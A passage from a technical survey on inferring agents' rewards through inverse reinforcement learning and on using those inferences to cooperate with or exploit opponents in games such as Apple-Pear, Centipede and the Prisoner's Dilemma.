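So far the observer has known how the opponent turns rewards into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy and contains all of the agent's skills, mistakes and biases. The observer sees only the policy. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two, so behaviour alone rules out no reward function at all. For example, all of these explain why red takes pears:

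- Red gets a reward of 1 for whatever it actually does, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- Red gets a reward of −1 for whatever it actually does, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.
- Red has no preferences, and its planner produces this policy whatever the rewards are.

An observer can't rule out these explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. By this measure, the three explanations are among the simplest possible, because each takes little more code than the policy itself. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that replacing both the planner and the reward function with their opposites leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length, so an observer can't use simplicity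 to distinguish what an agent wants from what it wants to avoid.

They also conjecture that a sensible account of a person's goals and biases is more complex than these contrived ones. They argue that such an account would have to specify each bias precisely, including why an irrelevant number seems to shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Even without this conjecture, the observer would have no reason to reject the reversed reward function.

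More data can't solve the problem, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the policy perfectly. The observer also needs an assumption about which rewards are plausible or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The Boltzmann rule is one such assumption. It excludes the reversed explanation by treating better actions as more likely. If the rule is wrong, the observer can mistake incompetence for kindness, as it might when a player leaves apples unharvested in Gathering.

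### When the assumed link is slightly wrong

Any practical rule for how rewards lead to behaviour will be somewhat inaccurate. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which inaccuracies the standard rules can tolerate. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measured how wrong the inferred reward can become. Their measure of distance between two reward functions is 0 if both functions rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and usually about 0.5 if the functions are unrelated.

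They found that an error in the assumed discount factor, however small, can put the inferred reward about 0.5 away from the true one. In the earlier choice between the apple and the path, suppose red's true discount factor is 0.9 but the observer believes it is 0.91. The observer could then explain red's choices with a reward of −91 for stepping onto the path and 100.99 for the pear, since −91 + 0.91 × 100.99 = 0.90. With the correct discount factor, the same rewards make the path worth −0.11, so an agent using them would take the apple.

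Errors about the dynamics can similarly lead to wrong conclusions about preferences. Skalse and Abate give the example of a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to move right ends up directly to the right or on one of the two diagonals, each with probability 1/3. A reward of 1 for each of these outcomes has the same average as a reward of −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. On a grid that isn't slippery, moving right earns 1 under the first set of rewards and −1 under the second.

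Even with the right discount factor and dynamics, a tiny error in the observed action probabilities can reverse the inferred preference. If λ = 1, red picks a pear over an apple 50.25% of the time when the pear is worth 0.01 more, and 49.75% of the time when it is worth 0.01 less. An observer would need about 160,000 choices to tell these cases apart reliably. Excluding small rewards doesn't solve this, because a large reward function can consist almost entirely of shaping, which doesn't affect behaviour, plus a tiny part that does.

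Other errors are harmless. A wrong λ only rescales the inferred rewards and leaves the ranking of policies intact. λ did affect the observer's conclusions in the gift example, because the observer had seen a single choice and was comparing three candidates of fixed size, so it couldn't rescale them to compensate. Skalse and Abate also prove that if an observer only needs to know which policies are best for the opponent, the Boltzmann rule can be wrong about the pattern of mistakes, as long as the action the opponent takes most often in each state is the best one. This holds only while the environment stays the same.

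The negative results are worst-case results, because one pair of reward functions that the observer could confuse is enough to break the guarantee. An observer with a sensible prior would be unlikely to choose rewards of −91 and 100.99 when 0 and 1 fit almost as well, and Skalse and Abate note that restricting the candidates to simple reward functions may avoid some of the problems. Experiments suggest that the problem still matters in practice. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues, who found that wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred rewards, and that the errors shrank as the models became more accurate.

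### Watching the same agent with different partners

One ambiguity arises only when there are several agents. If red leaves a pear for blue, it may care about blue, or it may just not like pears. Villin and Dimitrakakis study how to separate the two. In their model, each agent *i* has an intrinsic reward *r*ᵢ, which depends on the state and its own action, and it maximises

Rᵢ = *r*ᵢ + *w*ᵢ × (average of the other agents' intrinsic rewards)

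Because the weight applies to an average, a group of *n* agents has a common reward when every weight is *n* − 1.

The model assumes that the agents know each other's intrinsic rewards and that each agent has the same weight for everyone. The second assumption excludes reciprocators, who care more about those who cooperate with them.

Even if the observer knows all the weights, one group's behaviour doesn't determine the intrinsic rewards. Under the Boltzmann rule, the logarithm of an action's probability, divided by λ, equals the action's value minus the state's value. The observer can therefore infer how much better one action is than another, but not how good the state is. In a game with 512 states and five actions, each agent has 2,560 unknown rewards, but its policy contains only 2,048 independent numbers because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The 512 undetermined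 numbers, one for each state, correspond to the potential function in potential-based shaping.

Observing an agent in a second group helps reveal its preferences because the new partners change what its actions lead to. In red's choice between the apple and the path, if a new partner, green, takes the pear half the time before red can reach it, the path is worth only 0.45 to a red that likes pears, which should usually take the apple. If red likes the path itself, it should keep choosing the path. To stay hidden, reward shaping would have to leave red's behaviour unchanged with green as well as with blue.

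Whether two groups are enough depends on a rank condition. For each action *a* and each group, let T*ₐ* be the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state to another when the agent takes *a* and its partners follow their policies. The observer places the matrices I − γT*ₐ* for the two groups side by side, with one row of blocks per action. If the combined matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states, the only shaping that fits both groups is the same constant in every state. The observer can then determine a selfish agent's intrinsic rewards up to a constant. For an agent with a non-zero weight, the observer must also see its partners in two suitable groups, because changes in their rewards could otherwise hide changes in its own.

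By the main theorem, the observer can also determine the weights exactly if every agent appears in two groups that meet the condition. One extra agent is enough to form these groups. In a two-player game, for example, three agents make three pairs, and each agent appears in two. If red leaves pears for blue but takes them when playing with an agent that has no use for them, it probably likes pears and cares about blue. If it leaves them in both cases, it probably doesn't want them.

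The theorem requires exact knowledge of the policies and of λ. Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that the rank condition is hard to check in practice, so they recommend using whatever groups are available and representing the remaining uncertainty with Bayesian inference. They propose two methods:

- The direct reward posterior computes the equilibrium for each candidate set of rewards and weights, then asks how likely the recorded actions are in that equilibrium.
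- The policy-oriented reward posterior first infers which policies could have produced the recordings. It then favours rewards under which those policies are close to an equilibrium.

The policy-oriented method needs a measure of closeness, which can be either the imitation gap or the stability gap. The imitation gap is the most that any agent could gain by changing its policy. The stability gap measures how far each agent's policy is from the Boltzmann response to the other agents' policies, and it takes much less computation. It still uses the Boltzmann rule as its standard of good play, although Villin and Dimitrakakis present the policy-oriented method as free of a behavioural assumption. They say it is unclear whether either gap captures human irrationality.

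### Tests in random games and a kitchen

The first experiments used random three-player games with 512 states and five actions. Four agents, with weights between −5 and 5, could form four different groups of three. Every method received 200 recordings of 1,000 steps, either from one group or from all four. The comparison methods were marginal Q-learning and adversarial IRL, which can use only one group. In the table, random guessing would give a weight error of 1, and errors in the intrinsic rewards are shown as multiples of the lowest one.

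| | Weights, four groups | Weights, one group | Rewards, four groups | Rewards, one group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy-oriented, stability gap** | 0.024 | 0.352 | 1 | 7.3 |
| **Policy-oriented, imitation gap** | 0.392 | 1.431 | 5.2 | 15 |
| **Direct** | 0.040 | 0.059 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| **Marginal Q-learning** | – | 0.855 | – | 23 |
| **Adversarial IRL** | – | 3.313 | – | 24 |

With the stability-gap method, spreading the same number of recordings over four groups cut the error in the weights by a factor of about 15. The direct method did surprisingly well with a single group, but the simulated agents played the kind of equilibrium it assumes, and its priors probably removed some of the ambiguity. The direct method also took about 16 times as long as the stability-gap method, and in four-player games it became less accurate as the number of recordings grew.

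Villin and Dimitrakakis also varied the priors and the randomness of the agents. Inference became difficult both when the agents acted almost at random and when they rarely made mistakes. With a nearly uniform prior over rewards, the estimates of intrinsic rewards were no better than guessing, so the good results depended partly on what the observer assumed in advance.

The second test used a small version of Overcooked with 3,420 states and three simulated chefs, two of whom worked at a time. One chef was intrinsically rewarded for delivering soup, another for cooking it, and the third for both. All of them were selfish or slightly hostile, with weights between −0.25 and 0. After inferring the rewards from 1,000 recordings, Villin and Dimitrakakis replaced one chef with an artificial partner and gave it a weight between −8 and 8 on the remaining chef's inferred intrinsic reward. They then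 compared this partner with one that knew the true rewards.

With recordings from all three pairs, the stability-gap method produced partners that behaved almost like the informed partner at every weight, although the recordings included no kind chef. The error in the remaining chef's return was 0.025, compared with 0.330 with recordings from one pair, 0.450 for marginal Q-learning and 0.548 for direct imitation.

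With marginal Q-learning, giving the partner a higher weight on the chef's reward did not increase the chef's return and sometimes lowered it, so an agent designed to be kind could act like an adversary. This probably happened because the method did not separate the chefs' hostility from their intrinsic rewards. For example, a chef may stand in front of the pot to annoy a colleague. An observer who misses the hostility may conclude that the chef enjoys standing there. A partner built to help this chef would then let the chef stay there, which gets in the way of making soup.

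Both tests used recordings of simulated agents whose behaviour fitted the model. The results show that observing an agent with different partners can help separate its intrinsic rewards from its altruism when the assumed link between rewards and behaviour is right, but they don't address the errors that Skalse and Abate analysed.

### Which ambiguities matter for predicting and which for helping?

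If blue only wants to predict what red will do in familiar situations, and neither agent changes its policy, blue doesn't need to resolve any of these ambiguities. All the candidates that fit red's policy make the same predictions.

Some ambiguities in red's inferred rewards affect prediction once blue changes its own behaviour. Shaping and redistribution no longer cancel, because red's actions now lead to different states. Red may also reach states it has never visited, where the candidate reward functions differ. If there are several equilibria, even knowing red's rewards perfectly may not be enough to predict which one the two agents will settle into. When red meets a new partner, it also matters whether its past behaviour came from its own tastes or from concern for others. These problems affect an agent that plans to exploit red as much as one that plans to help it.

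Getting the scale or sign of red's rewards wrong matters for a helper but not for an exploiter, whose predictions can still be correct. Multiplying the rewards by ten and dividing λ by ten leaves every prediction the same, even in new environments, and so does reversing both the rewards and the planner. A helper that gets the scale wrong may make large sacrifices for small benefits to red, or refuse small sacrifices that would do red a lot of good. One that gets the sign wrong will work towards the outcomes red likes least, even though it predicts red's every move correctly.

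## How does a model of another agent's values become a policy?

An estimate of red's reward function doesn't by itself determine what blue should do. Blue can let the estimate change what it wants, or use it only to predict red. Researchers often describe the choice as one between cooperation and exploitation, but blue has four options:

- It can adopt red's values, which means applying red's reward function to its own actions. If red likes pears, blue starts picking pears for itself.
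- It can serve red's values with a positive weight *w* on red's reward, so that it gains when red gets pears.
- It can oppose red's values with a negative *w*, so that it gains when red goes without.
- It can keep its own reward function and play a best response to the behaviour it expects from red.

An agent can use a model of another agent's values to serve or oppose it, and these are the uses people recognise most readily. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) notes that even young infants can tell whether one agent is helping or hindering another's attempt to get up a hill. Morri and colleagues train a cooperative policy by adding a weighted estimate of the other agent's value, and a defecting policy by subtracting it.

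The four uses can lead to surprising behaviour in Apple-Pear. Suppose again that blue likes apples best and red only takes pears. The table shows what blue does with one apple and one pear in two situations.

| | Blue picks one fruit before red arrives | Both arrive together and can go for everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Adopt red's values** | Pear | Both fruits |
| **Serve (*w* = 1)** | Apple | Apple only |
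| **Oppose (*w* = −1)** | Pear | Both fruits |
| **Best response** | Apple | Both fruits |

When blue picks first, taking the apple gives each agent 1. Taking the pear gives blue 0.5 by its original rewards and leaves red with nothing. If blue has adopted red's preference for pears, it takes the pear, as an enemy would, and both agents end up worse off than if blue had been selfish.

Exploitation strictly means raising one's own return by using the other agent's predictable behaviour, so only the best response qualifies. When both agents arrive together, blue tries to take everything and earns 1.25, because red predictably leaves the apple alone. A best response doesn't have to harm the other agent. When blue picks first, it leaves red with the pear, and over many rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate until near the end.

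Opposing red, which means giving its reward a negative weight *w*, is different from exploiting it. If red's policy is fixed, no objective can earn blue more than the best response does. In a zero-sum game, red's reward is the negative of blue's, so blue's own reward plus *w* times red's equals (1 − *w*) times its own, and every negative *w* leads to the same policy as *w* = 0. In other games, blue may have to give up reward to hurt red, as it does when it takes the pear before red arrives. Hurting an opponent that adapts can still increase blue's total reward if it makes the opponent act more favourably towards blue afterwards, but then a far-sighted selfish agent would do it too.

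### How much weight does cooperation need?

The Prisoner's Dilemma hides the difference between opposing and exploiting, because defecting both raises a player's own payoff and lowers the other's. It does show how large a positive weight has to be. With the payoffs used so far, a player that adds *w* times the other's payoff to its own values the four outcomes as follows:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
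|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 + 3*w* | 4*w* |
| **Defect** | 4 | 1 + *w* |

Cooperating is better against a cooperator if 3 + 3*w* > 4, and against a defector if 4*w* > 1 + *w*. Both conditions reduce to *w* > 1/3, because defecting raises the player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 3 whatever the other player does. Above that weight, cooperation is dominant, meaning it is better against either choice.

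Other payoffs can separate the two thresholds. In a common version of the game, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 instead of 4. Defecting against a cooperator then gains the player 2 and lowers the other player's payoff by 3, so cooperation requires a weight above 2/3. Defecting against a defector gains the player 1 and lowers the other player's payoff by 4, so a weight above 1/4 is enough. A player whose weight is between 1/4 and 2/3 prefers to cooperate with a defector and defect against a cooperator, which is unlikely to be what a designer wants from a kind agent.

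Some methods use a weighted average instead of a sum. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019), an agent imagines swapping places with the other and uses its own experience to estimate how good that position would be. It then averages this value with its own, weighted by a "selfishness" parameter. At a selfishness of 1, the agent is an ordinary Q-learner. As selfishness approaches 0, it comes to pursue only what it believes the other agent's reward to be. Giving the other agent's value a weight of 1/3 in a sum corresponds to a selfishness of 0.75.

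Neither form makes cooperation depend on how the other agent behaves. With *w* = 0.5, a player keeps cooperating with a permanent defector and earns 0 every round. Inequity aversion, a preference from behavioural economics, instead subtracts one penalty from the agent's reward for every unit it is ahead of the other agent and another for every unit it is behind. In the original Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting against a cooperator is then worth 4 minus four times the penalty for being ahead, so the agent cooperates with a cooperator if that penalty exceeds 1/4. It always defects against a defector, because cooperating would earn it 0 and put it behind. The drawback is that the agent has to compare reward levels, so it needs to know how large the other's rewards are and where their zero point lies.

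### Rossi's test in the Centipede game

Martina Rossi, in *Opponent Modelling using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis at the University of Bologna from the academic year 2019/2020, tested the additive approach directly. Her agent uses deep Q-learning, which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of a table. It learns from the reward

r_total = r_own + β × r_inferred

where r_inferred is the opponent's reward as estimated by maximum entropy IRL from earlier games between the two. Rossi wanted a single agent that would cooperate or exploit depending on β. The parameter looks like *w*, but it multiplies an estimate rather than the opponent's true reward.

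In the Centipede game, two players split a growing pot of money. In Rossi's version, the pot starts at 2 and grows by 2 at each step, up to 12 at step six. At every step, both players choose at the same time whether to pass or take, and the game ends as soon as either player takes.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A player who takes alone** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
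| **The other player, or each player if both take** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

If both pass at step six, each gets 6. If both pass at an earlier step, the game simply goes on.

Rossi trained the agent against two scripted opponents. One always passes, and the other passes until step six and then takes. The best response to the first is to take at step six, for a payoff of 7, and the best response to the second is to take at step five, for a payoff of 6. She ran each setting ten times, with 5,000 games per run against the first opponent and 20,000 against the second.

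| Opponent | β | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Always passes** | 0 | Earns 7 after about 1,000 games by taking at step six |
| **Always passes** | 5 | Earns about 6, the result of sharing |
| **Always passes** | −2.7 | Improves slightly faster than with β = 0, then fluctuates much more |
| **Takes at step six** | 0 | Earns about 6 after 13,000 games; takes at step five in 80% of runs |
| **Takes at step six** | −2.5 | Improves faster at first, then does about as well as with β = 0; takes at step five in 80% of runs |

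With β = 5, the inferred reward clearly changed what the agent learned, since a plain learner never stayed cooperative against an opponent it could exploit. The inferred reward was much less useful for exploitation. The plain learner found the best response to each opponent without knowing the opponent's preferences, so a negative β could at most speed up learning. Even that gain is uncertain, because Rossi tried several values between 0 and −5 and picked out the most successful one after only ten runs each. She concluded that the inferred reward was not particularly useful against the passer. She pointed out that a plain learner quickly solves such a simple game, and that the opponent's worst outcome need not be the agent's best.

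It is less clear whether the agent with β = 5 was serving its opponent or had adopted the opponent's values. The scripted passer has no preferences and would pass even if passing lost it money, but IRL still returns a reward function that favors passing. An agent that adopts this function will pass too, whether or not it cares about the opponent's winnings.

Playing against the last-step taker would distinguish the two explanations. If the agent passes throughout, it gets 5 and the taker gets 7. If it takes at step five, it gets 6 and the taker gets 4. Passing lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the taker's by 3, so an agent that serves the taker by giving the taker's payoff a weight above 1/3 would keep passing, while an agent that has adopted the taker's values would learn to take. Rossi expected a positive β to produce cooperation or defection depending on how the opponent behaves,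 which is adoption rather than service. In one-to-one games against the taker, however, she tested only negative values of β.

She put agents with positive β in populations with defectors in a series of experiments. Each population had 20 agents, and every pair played 50 games in each of 20 tournament rounds. The populations ranged from one plain learner among 19 passers to ten plain learners and ten agents with β = 5. As the number of learners grew, average rewards fell and varied more, and the agents moved towards taking at the first step. When last-step takers replaced half of the scripted passers, rewards fell further and more of the learners stopped cooperating.

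Rossi suggests that many agents learning at once make the game unstable, which favours its Nash equilibrium of taking immediately. She also thinks that the agents with β = 5 were aligning themselves with the defectors. The experiments can't show how much each factor contributed, because every population with more than one learner contained equal numbers of plain learners and agents with β = 5. Imitation of the scripted takers can't fully explain taking at step one, since they wait until step six. An agent that takes at step one against them gets 2, but could get 6 by waiting until step five.

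### Why the sign of β flips in Apple Picking

Rossi's second environment, Apple Picking, is a simplified version of Gathering. Two agents start in opposite corners of a 4-by-4 grid with six apples, three closer to each agent. An apple is worth 10, and agents receive small penalties for entering empty cells and for trying to leave the grid. The apples don't grow back and there is no beam, so Rossi counts an agent as cooperative if it leaves the other agent's half alone. The scripted opponent cooperates by following a fixed route that picks only its own three apples.

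In its most common strategy, the plain learner took five of the six apples, which is the maximum because the opponent picks one with its first move. In 70% of runs, the learner ended with what Rossi calls a finite strategy, one that finishes the game instead of wandering until the 100-action limit.

She then added the inferred reward in two ways. In the mirrored version, she rotated the grid by 180 degrees before looking up the reward, so the agent judged its own situation as if it were in the opponent's corner. In the general version, she did not rotate the grid and used the inferred reward only in states that the opponent had visited.

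| Agent | Runs ending in a finite strategy | What it learned |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain learner** | 70% | Usually took five apples |
| **Mirrored, β = 2.5** | 30% | Copied the opponent's strategy exactly in 20% of all runs |
| **General, β = 1.5** | 60% | Usually followed a route like the opponent's, plus one extra apple |
| **General, β = −1.5** | 10% | Took a more cooperative route |

With a positive β, the agent cooperated in the mirrored version and competed in the general one. It cooperated in the general version only with a negative β, whereas a positive β had produced cooperation in the Centipede game.

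The reason is that the inferred reward in Apple Picking attaches to positions. It assigns a high value to standing on an apple, and the value goes to whoever stands there. To serve the opponent, blue would have to maximise

r_own + *w* × (inferred reward at red's position)

but in the general version Rossi's agent maximised

r_own + β × (inferred reward at its own position)

A positive β then draws the agent to the apples that the opponent wants, and a negative one keeps it away from them. The mirrored version also looks up the agent's own position, but the rotation turns the opponent's apples into the agent's own, so adopting the opponent's values leads the agent to its own half. In the Centipede game, the state is the step number, the last two actions and the size of the pot. Both players share this state, so there is no need to choose whose position to use.

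Rossi describes positive values of β in the general version as favouring exploitation, but they produced less exploitation than plain selfishness did. With β = 1.5, the most common strategy took four apples, one fewer than the plain learner's, because the agent was partly copying an opponent that restrains itself and takes a route with only three. The evidence that a negative β leads to cooperation is thin, since 10% of ten runs is a single run.

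All the agents that used inferred rewards had lower average rewards than the plain learner, and most finished the game less often. Rossi blames several sources of instability. The inferred reward that the agent is learning to maximise changes during training as the agent collects new demonstrations. The inferred reward can also cancel the small penalty for entering empty cells, which removes the incentive to finish quickly. Maximum entropy IRL also took much longer to run on this small grid than on the Centipede game, so she halved the number of iterations.

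Rossi first described the states using features she had designed herself, such as the number of apples left and the direction of the nearest one. The agent did much better when she used the raw grid instead, although she compared the two with only one run for each value of β.

### Putting two agents' rewards on one scale

The Centipede results also show that β can't be read as a weight on the opponent's true payoff. At step six, an agent facing a passer can take and get 7, leaving the opponent 5, or pass so that both get 6. If the agent gives the opponent's payoff a weight of *w*, passing is better when 6 + 6*w* > 7 + 5*w*, or *w* > 1. So if the added reward had been the opponent's true payoff, a weight just above 1 would have been enough to make the agent share.

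The negative values don't fit the true payoffs either. Taking at step *k* gives the agent *k* + 1 and the opponent *k* − 1, so the agent values this at (*k* + 1) + *w*(*k* − 1), which falls as *k* increases if *w* is below −1. With a true weight of −2.7, the agent would have taken at step one and earned 2 just to keep the opponent at 0. Instead, its average reward at first rose faster than the plain learner's.

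Both results would make sense if the inferred rewards were between about 0.2 and 0.37 times the size of the true ones. A β of 5 would then correspond to a weight above 1, and −2.7 to a weight between −1 and 0. But the inferred reward may also differ in shape from the true payoffs, since it was a weighted sum of the four numbers that describe the state. In any case, behaviour doesn't reveal the scale of a reward function, so the right β depends on the scale the IRL algorithm happens to produce, and a β of 5 doesn't measure how generous an agent has to be.

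A common remedy is to rescale the inferred rewards before adding them to the agent's own. *EMOTE* (Senadeera et al., 2023) describes an earlier framework for "sympathetic" agents that multiplies the inferred rewards by a constant, so that their absolute values have the same total as those of the agent's own rewards. In the earlier example with 13 visits, IRL estimated red's weights as 2.20 for a pear and 1.10 for an apple, which total 3.30. Blue's rewards of 1 and 0.5 total 1.50. Multiplying red's weights by 1.50/3.30 gives 1 for a pear and 0.5 for an apple, which are red's true rewards. But the method would give the same result if red's true rewards were 0.1 and 0.05, because it assumes that both agents care equally strongly overall. Senadeera et al. add that such simple scaling may fail in more complex problems.

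EMOTE estimates the other agent's values from the learner's own. It assumes that the two agents have analogous goals. In Apple-Pear, for example, the learner (blue) seeks apples and the other agent (red) seeks pears. A neural network, the Imagination Network, changes the scene that red sees into one in which blue would do what red did. Here, it would learn to swap the apples and pears. Blue then runs the changed scene through its own Q-function to estimate how much red values each action, and derives red's rewards from these estimates.

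The training of the Imagination Network balances two aims: making blue's preferred action in the changed scene match red's actual action, and changing the scene as little as possible. The second aim keeps walls and floors in place, so a person can see from the changed scene which objects the network treats as equivalent. The method also avoids the mistake that a plain role swap would make in Apple-Pear.

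The estimated rewards are on roughly the same scale as blue's own, so blue can add the two without rescaling. But EMOTE gets this shared scale by assuming that red values a pear as much as blue values an apple, and red's behaviour gives no evidence that it does. The method also requires an opponent with a fixed policy and the same set of actions as the learner.

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) goes further by dropping preference inference. Each agent learns to predict its own rewards, then applies the same prediction to what it sees the others do and experience. If all agents have the same reward function, this estimates the others' actual rewards. Otherwise, it estimates the reward the agent itself would have received in their place. Because the method doesn't use the other agents' choices as evidence of their preferences, it doesn't require them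 to be competent.

The tests used three games where selfish learners fail to cooperate. In Escape Room, for example, pulling a lever costs 1, and if at least three of five agents pull it at once, every agent at the door earns 10. The best total is 17, from three agents pulling and two leaving through the door. Selfish learners earned nothing, because pulling only helps other agents. The best agents with self-referenced estimates reached 17, as did agents that could see everyone's true rewards. In Commons Harvest, where agents must leave some apples so that others can regrow, agents that saw the true rewards collected more in total.

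With more than two agents, a positive weight on the others' average reward also does not specify who should benefit. In Clean Up, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, but cleaning earns no reward. In the most productive group of five, the agents could see each other's true rewards and valued the others' average reward. The group collected 1,530 apples, but its poorest agent earned nothing, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. The best group with inequity aversion and self-referenced estimates collected about 12% fewer apples, but each agent did about a fifth of the cleaning and got a similar share of the apples.

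Inequity aversion worked in that game only because the agents also estimated future rewards. An agent that has just cleaned the river seems to be behind one that has just eaten an apple, even though new apples are about to grow for the cleaner. Agents strongly averse to being ahead stopped eating altogether when they compared only past rewards. But when each agent could see only part of the map, the estimates of future rewards became misleading, and cooperation among the inequity-averse agents collapsed.

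Mohamed and colleagues also tried a version of Clean Up in which two of the five agents valued an apple at 2 instead of 1. An agent that judges others by its own rewards can't detect this difference. The two agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the others. But the same happened when agents could see the true rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm the wrong estimates did.

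### Does better prediction make an agent more cooperative?

An agent can improve its model of another agent without giving more weight to that agent's payoffs. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) separates these two changes in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The study's agents use active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which agents choose actions that minimise a quantity called expected free energy. Here, that means maximising a weighted average of both players' expected payoffs, with a bonus in some versions for actions that would reveal more about the partner.

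The experimenters set the share of the weight that goes to the partner's payoff. They used the version of the game in which defecting against a cooperator gives a payoff of 5, so cooperation becomes dominant at *w* = 2/3, a share of 0.4. Every agent predicted its partner's actions from the history of play. Some also used Bayesian inference to estimate how inclined the partner was to cooperate, how much it reciprocated, how consistent it was and how much it cared about others.

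The table shows how often both players cooperated when the partner had a share of 0.7 and therefore cooperated almost always.

| Agent's share for the partner | Simple prediction | With Bayesian inference |
|---|---|---|
| **0.2** | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| **0.3** | 11.7% | 13.7% |
| **0.4** | 46.9% | 52.8% |

At shares of 0.5 and above, cooperation was close to its maximum with either method. Better inference added at most 5.8 percentage points, while raising the share from 0.3 to 0.4 added more than 35.

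Even perfect knowledge of the partner would have left the results about where simple prediction put them. The agents follow the Boltzmann rule with a precision of 4, so an agent certain that its partner will cooperate would itself cooperate 1.8%, 12% and 50% of the time at these three shares. The small gains may come from the bonus for learning about the partner, which Albarracin and colleagues didn't test separately.

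Inference mattered more when both players gave the same weight to the other's payoff. At a weight of 0.3, it raised mutual cooperation from 1.5% to 19.5%, and at 0.4 from 28.5% to 53%. These effects are larger than the "modest" one Albarracin and colleagues describe in their summary. But when neither player gave any weight to the other's payoff, mutual cooperation stayed at zero with or without better inference. Spiteful pairs, who gave it negative weight, defected together in 100% of rounds, compared with 99.9% for selfish pairs, as one would expect in a game where the selfish action also harms the other player.

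Caring about the partner also lowered an agent's payoff when the partner didn't reciprocate. An agent with a share of 0.6 earned nothing against a permanent defector, which got 5 per round. The agent predicted the defections almost perfectly but cooperated anyway, because its objective included no way to stop caring about the partner.

The comparison with selfish agents is of limited use because those agents considered only the current round, where no prediction could have made them cooperate. Prediction can matter much more when an agent plans ahead. Albarracin and colleagues tested an agent with a share of 0.3 against tit-for-tat, which reciprocates cooperation in the next round. When the agent considered one round at a time, it cooperated 47% of the time and earned 2.37 per round. When it looked two rounds ahead, with the same share, it cooperated 94.7% of the time and earned 2.93.

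## When does cooperating pay better than exploiting?

A selfish agent that plans ahead should cooperate with an opponent that reciprocates and exploit one that cooperates no matter what the agent does. It usually can't be sure which type it is facing, so the best policy depends on how likely each type is and how much reward it would lose from each mistake.

### What each mistake costs

Suppose the agent plays the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with γ = 0.9, and the opponent is tit-for-tat, an unconditional cooperator or a permanent defector. The agent can either play tit-for-tat itself or always defect. Mutual cooperation in every round gives a discounted return of 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30. Always defecting against tit-for-tat earns 4 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a return of 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 13. A policy's regret is the difference between its return and that of the better of the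 two policies against the same opponent.

| | Tit-for-tat | Always-cooperate | Always-defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays tit-for-tat** | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| **Agent always defects** | 13 | 40 | 10 |
| **Regret of playing tit-for-tat** | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| **Regret of always defecting** | 17 | 0 | 0 |

Exploiting a reciprocator lowers the agent's payoff by 17, and cooperating with an unconditional cooperator instead of exploiting it lowers the payoff by 10. Testing whether a defector will cooperate lowers it by only 1, because the agent loses out only in the first round.

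If the opponent is an unconditional cooperator with probability *p* and otherwise plays tit-for-tat, always defecting is better when 10*p* > 17(1 − *p*), which requires *p* above 17/27, or about 63%. If the opponent is either tit-for-tat or a permanent defector, cooperating is better when the probability of tit-for-tat is above 1/18, or about 6%. An agent that assigns equal probability to all three types should cooperate, because cooperating earns 17 more than always defecting against tit-for-tat and only 10 + 1 less in total against the other two.

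These regrets count only the agent's own payoff. Exploiting an unconditional cooperator raises the agent's payoff by 10 and lowers the opponent's by 30, so an agent that gives the opponent's payoff a weight above 1/3 would not exploit the cooperator even if certain of its type.

A preference model can help estimate the probabilities before the game starts. Cooperating in this game lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, as the gift did in the earlier example. Suppose an opponent with *w* = 1 would cooperate unconditionally, a selfish one would play tit-for-tat, and the agent considers the two equally likely. If the agent then sees the opponent make such a gift to someone who can't repay it, the probability of *w* = 1 rises to 77% (with λ = 1), above the 63% threshold. A refusal would have lowered it to 14%. Stronger evidence that an opponent is kind therefore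 increases what a selfish agent can expect to gain by exploiting it.

### How the horizon changes the balance

Baumann explains that the prospect of retaliation can outweigh the temptation to defect. An agent loses more from retaliation when it gives more weight to future rewards. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, mutual cooperation is worth 6 and permanent defection against tit-for-tat is worth 5, so the agent loses only 1 by provoking a reciprocator.

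| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Regret of exploiting a reciprocator** | 17 | 1 |
| **Regret of sparing an unconditional cooperator** | 10 | 2 |
| **Regret of testing a defector's goodwill** | 1 | 1 |
| **Chance of an unconditional cooperator above which defecting pays, if the alternative is tit-for-tat** | 63% | 33% |
| **Chance of tit-for-tat above which cooperating pays, if the alternative is a permanent defector** | 6% | 50% |

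An agent that minimizes its largest possible regret would play tit-for-tat at γ = 0.9, which limits that regret to 10 instead of 17. At γ = 0.5, it would defect to limit it to 1 instead of 2.

In general, the first threshold is 1 − 1/(3γ). It reaches zero at γ = 1/3, below which defecting is better even against tit-for-tat. The threshold never rises above 2/3, however patient the agent is, because in each later round exploiting an unconditional cooperator gains 1 and conflict with tit-for-tat loses 2. The threshold also depends on the payoff for defecting against a cooperator. If that payoff were 5 instead of 4, the threshold at γ = 0.9 would fall from 63% to 44%.

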